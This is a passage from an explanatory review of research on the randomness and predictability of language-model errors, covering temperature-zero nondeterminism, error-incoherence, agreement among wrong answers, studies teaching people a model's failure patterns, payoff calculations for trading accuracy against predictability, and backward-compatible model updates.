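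The model at the top right is perfectly repeatable, but its errors on old questions tell a user nothing about new ones.

P(err|f), the chance of an error where the rule holds, doesn't separate the two issues. If it is 1/3 for questions with units, the model may have a 1/3 chance of failing on each such question, or it may always fail on a third of them and never on the rest. A user who asks each question once sees the same error rate either way. If she asks three times and takes the most common answer, the error rate falls to 26% or less in the first case and stays at 33% in the second.

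### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, and a program then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how a small difference can grow when the model works as an agent that uses tools. A customer support agent given the same complaint three times might ask a question in one run, look up the account in another and pass the case to a human in the third. Fixing the random numbers makes the choice of tokens repeatable only if everything else stays the same. But a database may change between runs, a tool may time out, or the agent may retrieve different documents.

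Many systems have a setting called temperature, which controls how often they pick less probable tokens. At zero they always pick the most probable one, so the same prompt should always give the same answer. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

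The cause is that computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. How busy the server is can therefore change a model's scores very slightly. When the researchers switched to software that keeps the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

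Tiny rounding differences change a model's choice of token only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed text alone and in a batch of 32. Only 62 of 32,640 choices changed (0.19%), all where the top two tokens had nearly equal scores. Running the same text alone twice changed nothing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several models and types of chip. Rounding hardly affects token probabilities close to 0 or 1, but it significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8.

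Even rare changes add up in a long answer. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, an answer of 1,000 tokens would have an 85% chance of at least one change. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. On a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of one of these had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, or about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. Changes in individual answers therefore largely cancel out in a large test, but they can still affect a user who asks one question.

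This variation is another case of representation mismatch. The prompt and the batch size may fully determine the answer, but the user can't see the batch, so the error looks random to her. She may also be unable to turn off the deliberate randomness in sampling. According to OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models, Claude 4.7 Opus no longer has settings for how it samples tokens.

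### How much of the error is inconsistency?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average between runs. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 if its answers vary but their average is correct.

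The table shows how this works for a question with four options, A to D, where A is correct. It uses the Brier score, one of several measures that Hägele and colleagues tried. Each answer has a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others, and its error is its squared distance from the correct answer.

| The model's answers | Error rate | Error-incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B every time | 100% | 0 |
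| A half of the time, B half of the time | 50% | 0.5 |
| A half of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 50% | 0.67 |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% of the time | 10% | 0.9 |

The last model is the best of the four and also has the highest error-incoherence. A model that usually answers a question correctly can only get it wrong occasionally, so high error-incoherence is not necessarily a bad sign.

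Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions, bugs in real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations that matter for safety. On the science and general-knowledge tests, the 30 samples came from ten prompts with different worked examples, each run three times. Changing the examples adds to the variance on these tests, so it may be larger than a user would see by repeating the same prompt.

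Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning in all these tasks. Questions that take more reasoning tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared long and short runs on the same question. The longer runs were much more incoherent, although accuracy was nearly the same. The same was true of runs that took more actions on the software bugs.

By contrast, giving a model a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that long reasoning doesn't by itself make a model inconsistent. A run may instead become long because the model has no clear way to solve the problem, which would also make its answers vary.

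Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors on both, but on the hardest questions bias fell faster than variance as model size increased.

Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The results also limit how well users can predict errors with any rule about questions. If a model is wrong in only some of its runs on a question, even someone who knew everything about the question couldn't say which runs would fail, so P(err|f) would be below 1 for every rule that covers that question.

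### Wrong answers that agree

People often deal with a model's inconsistent answers by asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. This works well if the wrong answers differ from each other, because a single wrong answer is then rarely more common than the right one. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike.

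The paper uses a collision index, the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is wrong five times, saying "12" three times and "15" twice. Four of the ten possible pairs of wrong answers match, so the index is 0.4.

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one is normally misleading, because the two also differ in their training. Qwen3 avoids this problem because its reasoning can be turned on or off without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Althoubi used two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and collected eight answers to every question in five tests. The table shows the average collision index.

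| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (maths) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, 4 options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (general, 10 options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, with a median rise of 0.133. Even without reasoning, wrong answers were far from random. If a model picked evenly among the wrong options, the index would be about 0.33 with four options and 0.11 with ten. Some of this agreement may arise simply because models can choose an option more often due to its position in the list. But Althoubi argues that this can't explain the rise, because the weights and prompts are the same with and without reasoning.

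The index rose in all ten comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if the comparisons were independent. But the comparisons come from only two models, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, and several of the individual differences could be due to chance. The index also covers only questions with at least two wrong answers, and with reasoning, fewer questions qualify and those that do are harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. One comparison had too few questions left, but the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.124.

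### Do the two findings conflict?

One study links longer reasoning to less consistent errors, while the other finds that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. The two results are compatible because the collision index excludes right answers, while error-incoherence also counts switching between right and wrong answers.

For a single multiple-choice question, the definitions give an exact relation between the two. Let q be the model's error rate on the question and C the chance that two of its wrong answers match. With the Brier score, each wrong answer adds 2 to the error, so the average error is 2q. The squared bias is q² for the correct option plus q²C for the wrong ones. The rest is variance, so

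error-incoherence = 1 − q(1 + C)/2.

If the error rate stays the same, error-incoherence falls when wrong answers agree more often. But reasoning usually also lowers the error rate, which raises error-incoherence. Suppose reasoning cuts the error rate q from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the agreement between wrong answers, C, from 0.4 to 0.6. Error-incoherence then rises from 0.44 to 0.68, even though wrong answers agree more often. Reasoning can improve accuracy a lot. For the smaller Qwen3 model, turning it on cut the share of AIME problems with at most three of eight answers right from 80% to 17%.

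Long runs were more incoherent than short ones even though their accuracy was about the same, so a lower error rate can't explain the difference. But that comparison is between long and short reasoning, while Althoubi compares reasoning with none. Althoubi cites Ghosal and colleagues, who found that a model's answers became more varied when it had to reason past the point where it would normally stop. Turning reasoning on could therefore make wrong answers more alike, while very long reasoning makes answers more varied.

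Error-incoherence can also differ between models with the same accuracy and collision index. Suppose one model is always wrong about five questions out of ten and always right about the other five, while another is wrong half of the time about each of the ten. If each model's wrong answers to a given question are always the same, both have an accuracy of 50% and a collision index of 1, but error-incoherence is 0 for the first model and 0.5 for the second.

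A user can still detect some errors by asking twice, because if two answers to a factual question contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Althoubi measured how well agreement among eight answers separates right from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the smaller Qwen3 model, agreement scored 0.92 on MATH-500 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On the other four tests together, it scored 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without.

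Comparing a model's answers to the same question can't reveal the errors it makes every time. Tan and colleagues, whose work Althoubi summarises, looked at questions where a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples. A detector that relies on differences between samples scored 0.46 on these errors, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.88 on inconsistent errors. A user needs to know something about the question to predict these consistent errors.

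### Can a person state where a model fails?

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for failure patterns, descriptions of groups of questions on which a model errs unusually often. They judge each pattern by two numbers:

- **Coverage** is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, or P(f|err).
- **Error ratio** is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. If the ratio is r, then P(err|f) = r/(1 + r).

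To be useful, a pattern must cover many of a model's errors and few of the questions it gets right. "Complex problem solving" may cover most of the errors but also many questions the model gets right, while a very specific pattern may be reliable but hardly ever apply.

Stringham and colleagues treat a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5. A ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, so P(err|f) is 1/3 rather than 1/2. P(err|f) was 0.85 in the two-sided version of the Marvin game, where players hardly improved. A pattern that just meets the cutoff is about as reliable as the clue in the Stall Catchers experiment, where one assistant was wrong in 32% of the cases it labelled "stalled".

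MathCAMPS is a set of 4,900 school maths problems labelled with 49 educational standards, such as solving a certain type of equation. For GPT-4o, one standard met the cutoff and covered 11.2% of the errors. For GPT-3.5-turbo, five did, and together they covered 37.6%. Three Claude 3 models had between four and seven each. Each standard has about 100 problems. If a model gets about 10% of problems wrong overall, its error rate on 100 problems would almost never reach 33% by chance, so at least the stronger models' patterns are probably real.

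Coverage and error ratio aren't enough to calculate P(err|not f), the error rate outside the pattern, because it also depends on how often the model is wrong overall. The next table assumes both models get about 10% of the problems wrong and that their patterns just meet the cutoff.

| Model | Share of errors covered | Share of problems covered | Error rate inside the patterns | Error rate elsewhere |
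| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, one pattern | 11.2% | 3.4% | 33% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, five patterns | 37.6% | 11.3% | 33% | 7.0% |

If a user avoided GPT-4o on every problem that matched its error pattern, her risk of getting a wrong answer on the remaining problems would fall only from 10% to 9.2%. On the problems that match, replacing the model's answers with her own would help only if she could solve more than two-thirds of them. The pattern is more useful for deciding which answers to check. About three in every 100 problems would match it, and checking those would find three times as many errors as checking the same number at random.

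This pattern would also be very hard to discover from experience. Suppose a user already suspects it, gets feedback on every answer, and is trying to decide whether the model fails on a third of these problems or as rarely as on any others. By the same Bayesian reasoning as in the Marvin game, an ideal learner would need to see about 20 such problems to reach odds of 100 to 1. They make up only 3.4% of the total, so she would have to work through about 600 problems. A user with no particular pattern in mind would need many more.

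The figures may understate how regular the errors are. Stringham and colleagues left out one standard because accuracy on it was 0% and would have skewed the analysis. If that result is correct, P(err|f) is 1 for that standard, as it is for Marvin's simplest rules, though a fault in the problems or the grading might also explain the zero. They also looked only at labels that the dataset already had. A model could, for example, fail on problems with very long numbers, and no educational standard would reveal that pattern.

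The drop from five patterns to one could have happened even if the errors of better models are no harder to describe. Suppose a model fails on 40% of geometry problems and 10% of everything else. If a new version halves both rates, failures are still four times as common in geometry, so the pattern is just as clear. But the error ratio for geometry falls from 0.67 to 0.25, which no longer meets the cutoff. Stringham and colleagues note that very accurate models may need a lower cutoff.

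GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models make fewer mistakes on school maths, so the percentages are weak evidence of where current models fail. Researchers can still use coverage and error ratio to describe any model's errors.

A person can also state rules about how the model answers, such as "be suspicious of long answers". This rule has only one condition, and the user can check it without understanding the question. On MATH-500, Althoubi found that length separated right from wrong answers with scores of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models, on the same scale as for agreement. On multiple-choice tests, the scores were only 0.52 to 0.80. In most of the models, length also lost more accuracy than any other clue when Althoubi applied it to tests other than the one used to set it up. An answer that is suspiciously long for a maths problem may be normal for a science question, so a user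 would have to relearn the rule for each kind of task.

### Do people expect these failures?

Users usually guess what a model can do after seeing it answer a few questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) uses the term "human generalization function" for how seeing a model's answer to one question changes a person's beliefs about its answers to others. The researchers collected examples of these judgements and found that they were predictable. So people share assumptions about which abilities go together, and many will misjudge a model in the same way if its abilities don't fit those assumptions. Stringham and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a model write poems and answer intricate questions, and so assumes that it can do simple arithmetic.

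The 2024 study found that when mistakes carry a large penalty, a more capable model can do worse than a weaker one on the questions people choose to give it. In an invented example with Marvin's payoffs (4 cents for a right answer, minus 16 for a wrong one), half of the questions are easy and half are hard.

- An older model is right about 95% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones. People see it fail on hard questions and use it only for easy ones, which earns them 1.5 cents per question on average over all questions.
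- A newer model is right about 80% of the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones. People see it solve hard questions, assume that the easy ones are safe and use it for everything. They earn 1 cent per question.

People earn less with the newer model than with the older one, even though it is right about 85% of the time and the older one only about 60%. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, they would earn more with the newer model, 2.8 cents per question compared with 1.8.

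These judgements may have changed since 2024. The researchers expected they might as people came to know language models better, and recommended collecting new examples over time. In the 2026 diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, only people with little exposure to AI bid significantly less after seeing it fail on easy tasks, which hints at such a change. But experience may not be enough. In a small user study, Stringham and colleagues found that most people predicted a model's failures better after learning about its failure patterns. The 2024 study also measured what people infer from a single question, whereas regular users see hundreds of answers. It averaged over people, so it doesn't show whether a doctor and a programmer would draw the same conclusions from the same mistake.

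## Does telling people the error rule replace learning it?

Telling people when an AI fails saves them from having to discover the rule, but they still have to remember it, notice which cases it covers and know a better answer than the AI's. Telling them is sometimes enough. The StarCraft players improved once they had explanations of failures they hadn't worked out for themselves. In other experiments, people learned the rules they were taught, but their decisions didn't improve.

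A description of an AI's errors has to be specific to be useful. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review how people respond to chatbots' mistakes and find that general warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one experiment they cite, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Such a notice doesn't help people choose which answers to reject. Blanchard and colleagues think information about where a system fails is more promising, but few studies have tested it.

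### Teaching with selected examples

A teacher can also speed up the search for a rule by choosing which cases a learner sees. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) assumes that people remember an example and whether they should have relied on the AI, then apply that lesson to similar cases and follow their old habits in all others.

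Their program therefore chooses both an example and how far its lesson should extend. It finds the pair that would most reduce the mistakes the person and the AI make together, adds it to the teaching set and repeats the search. If all the cases that an example's lesson covers call for the same decision, this method is proven to achieve at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement that the best possible set of examples would bring. The proof holds only for people who generalise as the theory assumes. After four examples, the accuracy of a simulated learner who did so rose from 91% to 96% on an image task.

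Real people found it much harder. They answered questions about Wikipedia passages or let a simulated AI answer for them. The AI was always right on some topics, such as soccer or music, and always wrong on others. Mozannar and colleagues had first examined one of the best real models for this task but found only a few small groups of questions on which it tended to fail.

The 50 participants each studied nine examples from different topics. After answering a question, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, two contrasting examples that marked the limits of the lesson, and ten words typical of the topic. They then wrote down the lesson, and their notes stayed on the screen during a test of 15 new questions.

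Half of them wrote the right lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. With a comparison method, which selected examples differently and highlighted influential words, only 14 of 50 people wrote the right lessons.

Even people with the right lessons often failed to follow them. The AI was right about seven of the 15 test questions, so someone who handed it questions at random would score 47% on those questions on average. Participants with the right lessons scored 53%. They had the lessons in front of them, but may have had trouble deciding which topic a question belonged to. A program had formed the topics by comparing the passages, and a question about a film about a singer could plausibly belong to two of them.

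Over the whole test, people who wrote correct lessons scored nine points higher than those who wrote wrong ones. This doesn't show that the lessons helped, since people who write good lessons may also read passages more carefully. The taught group as a whole scored 58%. An untaught group scored the same, but it had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

### Rules written by a program

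Half of the participants could not put the rule into words, so the next step was to have a program do it. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues built one such system, IntegrAI, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). It uses records of how people answered alone and when they relied on the AI to look for groups of similar cases in which they should have relied on it more or less.

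A language model writes a description of each group after seeing some cases inside it and some outside. The system then searches for a case outside the group that fits the description well and a case inside that fits it badly, and has the language model revise the description. For a group of pictures of empty highways at night, the first description included the highway, the darkness and the weather, but not the lack of cars. The revisions added that the road was uncongested.

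Mozannar and colleagues taught people such rules for two tasks: looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU with help from GPT-3.5. The table shows people's average accuracy in each condition, which had about 50 people.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
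| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after learning the rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI and a recommendation beside matching cases, but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights, by about five points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests), but made no difference on the exam questions. Recommendations shown during the test about whether to use the AI's answer did not significantly help in either task.

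The traffic-light rules were the ones that worked, which is odd because they were very vague. One covered "various outdoor scenes during the daytime or nighttime" with several cars, traffic lights and signs. That describes a large share of all road photographs, and a person can't use the presence of traffic lights as a clue when her task is to find out whether there are any. By contrast, the exam rules named clear topics, such as psychology or US politics.

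The improvement on traffic lights may therefore owe more to practice than to the rules. Another group practiced on examples chosen by a different method, with feedback but no descriptions, and reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this group did not do significantly better than people who had no lessons, and conclude that familiarity with the task can't explain the whole effect. But the groups taught with and without descriptions differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the experiment doesn't show that the descriptions added anything.

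On the exam questions, people had little to gain from knowing where GPT-3.5 was weak, because they were usually less accurate than the model. Someone who is right 53% of the time would do worse by answering questions herself than by accepting the model's answers, even where the model is wrong a third of the time. Mozannar and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so people already had a sign that some answers were doubtful.

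The rules may also have been inaccurate. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could recover failure patterns already known from the labels in two datasets, and rated the match from 1 (none) to 5 (perfect). IntegrAI averaged between 2.4 and 3.1, depending on the model and dataset. Simply giving GPT-4o all the questions a model had got wrong, and asking what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 4.5. A description rated 3 often left out something important. For example, IntegrAI described questions on abstract algebra as complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning, which would also fit many questions in other branches of mathematics.

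### Descriptions next to the case

People don't have to remember a rule or recognise its cases if the software does both for them. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, showed people a short note whenever a case belonged to a group the AI did badly on. People might read that the AI was right about only 20% of such cases, or that it often confused two kinds of bird.

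The experiment covered fake hotel reviews, satellite images and photographs of birds. For each task, about 25 people worked alone, about 25 worked with a simulated AI, and about 25 worked with the AI and the notes. Everyone judged 30 cases. The AI was correct on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another. Its errors were therefore partly random, both inside and outside the groups the notes described.

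People with the notes were significantly more accurate than people without an AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate alone. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than people who had the AI without notes.

The notes had a clear effect on the difficult cases in only one of the six groups, which contained two species of woodpecker. People using the AI without notes did worse on these birds than people with no AI, and the notes removed that harm. Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that descriptions improved the checking of errors in all three tasks, which overstates these results.

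The review task shows that people can have all the information they need and still not use it. Each review was either genuine or fake, and the AI was right about only 20% of those with more than three exclamation marks. Always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer for these reviews would have been right 80% of the time. Yet people with the notes were not significantly more accurate on these reviews than the other groups. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Participants may have treated the note as a reason to judge the review themselves, and people in this task did that only slightly better than chance.

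The notes may have helped more with the cases they didn't mention. On ordinary reviews, people with the AI alone were about 14 points more accurate than people without it, and those who also had notes were about 21 points more accurate. The difference between the two gains was not significant, but people would plausibly trust an AI more elsewhere if its failures seemed confined to known groups. In the Marvin game, players likewise had the most to gain from accepting the AI's answers when it never failed outside the rule.

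People also seemed to need practice with the notes. In an exploratory analysis of the reviews, accuracy in the group with notes rose by about 0.6 points per case, or 18 points over the session. Some people without notes found a rule anyway. One wrote that the AI usually got the main class of bird right but could get the subclass wrong. This rule covers both difficult groups of birds and is shorter than the two separate descriptions.

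### Do people predict failures better after teaching?

Stringham and colleagues argue that the exam-question experiment used the wrong measure. A person may learn exactly when a model fails and still get the answer wrong because she can't solve the problem herself. So they reused the questions and rules from that experiment but asked people only whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain.

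Twenty participants judged 20 questions, learned the rules and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is usually considered large. An improvement of this size would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0009). The table shows some of the changes.

| Subject | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
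| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The rules name nearly all the subjects that improved but none of those that got worse, which participants seem to have matched to the wrong rule. One rule said the model was good at sociology, and people apparently applied it to moral scenarios. They expected the model to fail on 16 of these questions before teaching and on only three afterwards. They also seem to have applied a warning about mathematical and quantitative questions to statistics and machine learning. That is a reasonable reading of the warning, so the rule is at least partly at fault.

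The study had no group that answered twice without being taught, so participants may have improved partly because they had more time to think about the questions, although they did not see the correct answers in between. The participants were also unusual. Stringham and colleagues first tried recruiting online, but many people in a pilot misunderstood the task or answered carelessly, and rewriting the instructions didn't solve the problem. They then recruited doctoral students in their own field and those students' friends, to whom they could explain the task directly. People without graduate training in computer science improved more (20 points on average, against 11), but even they had help that ordinary users would lack.

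A bigger problem is how the study counted correct answers. Five questions matched none of the rules, and participants got credit for recognising this. No responses received this credit before teaching, when participants didn't know any rules, but 63% did afterwards. If these were five of the 20 questions, they alone would have raised the average score by about 16 points. The total gain was between 11 and 20 points, so much of it may reflect people learning when to answer "uncertain".

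The caption to a screenshot of the test also indicates that an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the teaching. This is different from correctly predicting what the model will do. If the model is wrong on a third of the questions that a rule covers, someone who expects it to fail on all of them follows the rule but predicts the model correctly on only a third of those questions. The study is therefore better evidence that people can learn and apply short rules than that they can predict individual errors.

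Studies need both this measure and team accuracy. Predictions matter if a user who distrusts the AI can turn to a colleague or a textbook, much as Marvin's players could press Compute. If she has only her own knowledge, team accuracy shows whether the lesson helped her. A study that measured both, and scored the predictions against the model's actual answers, could tell people who didn't learn the rule from people who learned it but had no better answer.

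### Finding a rule, remembering it and recognising its cases

The experiments left different parts of the work to the participants.

| Method | Finding the rule | Remembering it | Recognising its cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected examples | Participant, with help | Notes on screen | Participant |
| Rules taught beforehand | Program | Participant | Participant |
| Descriptions beside each case | Researchers | Software | Software |

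Simplicity matters most when people have to discover or remember an error rule. A rule with many conditions is harder to discover because people have to eliminate more alternatives, but once someone has written it down, a user can apply it like a checklist. A doctor might never discover that a program fails for old patients with high blood pressure and young patients with low blood pressure. If she reads this on a card, she needs only the patient's age and blood pressure to apply it. So a rule that is too complex to discover can still be usable if the user can check each of its conditions. None of these experiments compared short and long descriptions, so they don't show how long a usable description can be.

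A shorter description can make cases harder to recognise. "Mathematical questions" is easy to remember but leaves people unsure whether statistics is included. Adding "but not statistics" makes the rule less parsimonious but easier to apply. Plain wording also doesn't help if the rule depends on something the user can't see. For example, a player who sees only the size and shape of Marvin's objects can't apply a rule about their colour.

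Randomness in an AI's errors makes a rule harder to find, as the Marvin game suggests, but it doesn't make the rule harder to remember or the cases it covers harder to recognize. It can, however, make knowing the rule less valuable. A Marvin player who knew the rule would earn as much with one-sided errors as with clean ones, but with two-sided errors she could earn only a quarter as much, however clearly someone had explained the rule.

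## Should developers give up accuracy for errors that people can predict?

A less accurate AI can be the better adviser if users catch enough of its errors and can do better themselves on those cases. But a developer who can describe the errors can often correct them, or send those cases straight to a person, and then users don't need to learn to predict those errors.

Bansal and colleagues ended their 2019 study with four recommendations for AI systems that advise people:

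1. Build systems with parsimonious error boundaries.
2. Minimise the stochasticity of their errors.
3. Reduce task dimensionality where possible, either by removing irrelevant features or by weighing what each feature adds to the AI's accuracy against what it costs users in understanding.
4. When updating a system, avoid new errors on cases where users have learned to trust it.

The third can backfire, because errors that depend on a hidden feature look random to the user.

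If two models are about equally accurate, Bansal and colleagues would pick the one whose errors are less random. They also expect that a negligible loss of accuracy will often bring a larger gain for the human-AI team. If the more predictable model is less accurate, the developer has to estimate how many wrong answers users will accept from each model. The payoffs of the Marvin game can be used to calculate how large a loss of accuracy could be worthwhile.

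### What predictable errors are worth

Suppose Model A is right 90% of the time and its errors are scattered, so the user can do no better than accept every answer. With 4 cents for a right answer and a loss of 16 for a wrong one, she averages

0.90 × 4 − 0.10 × 16 = 2.0 cents a round.

Model B is right 85% of the time, but it always fails in one recognisable region and never outside it. A user who overrides it throughout that region earns 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents a round. A user who accepts every answer also loses 0.15 × 16 = 2.4 cents, which leaves 1.0 cent. A user who catches a share s of the errors and never overrides a right answer earns 1.0 + 2.4s cents, which equals Model A's 2.0 cents when s is about 42%.

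In 100 rounds, A makes 10 errors and B makes 15. She has to catch five of B's errors to accept no more wrong answers than she would with A. To earn as much as she would with A, she has to catch 6.25 on average, because an override earns nothing, while A would usually have earned her 4 cents.

The 42% can also be read as the share of rounds in which a user needs to know B's error rule. Suppose she knows nothing about B's errors at first, then learns the whole rule at once. Compared with using A, she loses 1 cent a round before that point and gains 1.4 cents a round after it, so in a 100-round game she comes out ahead if she learns the rule within 58 rounds. Her rule doesn't need to be exact. If it is too broad but catches every error, she can override up to 41% of B's right answers and still do as well as with A.

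The case for the more accurate model is stronger when mistakes cost less. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, the user would earn 3.2 cents a round with A and between 2.8 and 3.4 with B, depending on how many of B's errors they caught. The user would have to catch two-thirds of B's errors to earn as much as with A. A bad song suggestion does little harm, so the developer of an AI that suggests songs should probably choose the more accurate model.

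At the extreme, by this arithmetic, an AI that is right barely half of the time would be better than one that is right 90% of the time, as long as users always knew when the less accurate AI was right. This holds only because Compute is free and never wrong.

### When the user's own answer is costly or wrong

Real users who override an AI have to find the answer themselves, which takes effort and may fail. Suppose that the user's own answer is right with probability a, and that working it out costs her 4 cents, the same as she gives up by pressing Compute. An override then earns, on average,

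4a − 16(1 − a) − 4 = −20(1 − a) cents.

This is zero if she is always right and −2 cents if she is right 90% of the time. The table shows what share of B's errors she must catch for B to match A.

| How often the user's own answer is right | Average result of an override | Share of B's errors she must catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 cents | 42% |
| 90% | −2 cents | 48% |
| 80% | −4 cents | 56% |
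| 70% | −6 cents | 67% |
| 60% | −8 cents | 83% |
| 50% | −10 cents | A is better even if she catches them all |

Extra effort has the same effect as a lack of skill. If the user is always right but spends 4 cents more in time on each override, each override nets −4 cents and she must catch 56% of B's errors. If her own accuracy is below about 53%, she is better off with A however well she understands B.

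The doctor's accuracy on the cases that B gets wrong is the relevant measure here, and it may well be lower than her accuracy overall. If B fails on blurred scans because the image lacks detail, she will struggle with them too. A developer should therefore measure how well people do on the cases where the AI fails before giving up any accuracy to make those cases recognisable. People often fail to improve on an AI. A review of 106 experiments, cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

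### Updates that keep the user's knowledge valid

A user who has learned where an AI fails can lose that advantage when the developer updates it. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor whose program is right 95% of the time. After a year, she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on some elderly patients, and she accepts its wrong advice.

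They tested such updates in a 150-round version of the Marvin game. After 75 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group, the error rule became narrower, for example from "blue squares" to "small blue squares", so the update introduced no new errors. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously got right. Players did better after the compatible update, but those who got the incompatible one did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new rule.

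The payoffs make this unsurprising. A player who knows a clean rule earns 3.2 cents a round at 80% accuracy and 3.4 cents at 85%, so the more accurate Marvin can add at most 0.2 cents a round. If all the new errors fall outside the old rule and she keeps using it, she overrides the 20% of answers that are now right and accepts the 15% that are wrong, and her earnings fall to 0.2 cents a round. To profit from the update within the remaining 75 rounds, she would have to learn the new rule in about five. If learning it took 40 rounds, she would need another 600 to recover her losses. An incompatible update is therefore easier to justify if the new version will stay in use for a long time.

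Bansal and colleagues measure backward compatibility as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. To measure it under ordinary training, they trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, for three prediction tasks and two types of model. The second model performed better every time, but it made errors on many cases that the first had got right.

| Task | Compatibility, logistic regression | Compatibility, small neural network |
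| --- | --- | --- |
| Will a convict reoffend? | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Will a borrower fail to repay? | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | 0.40 | 0.76 |

A score of 0.40 means the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one got right. Few real updates involve 25 times as much data, so these scores may be lower than a typical update would produce.

Their remedy changes what the model is penalised for in training. A standard loss, L, is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The new loss is

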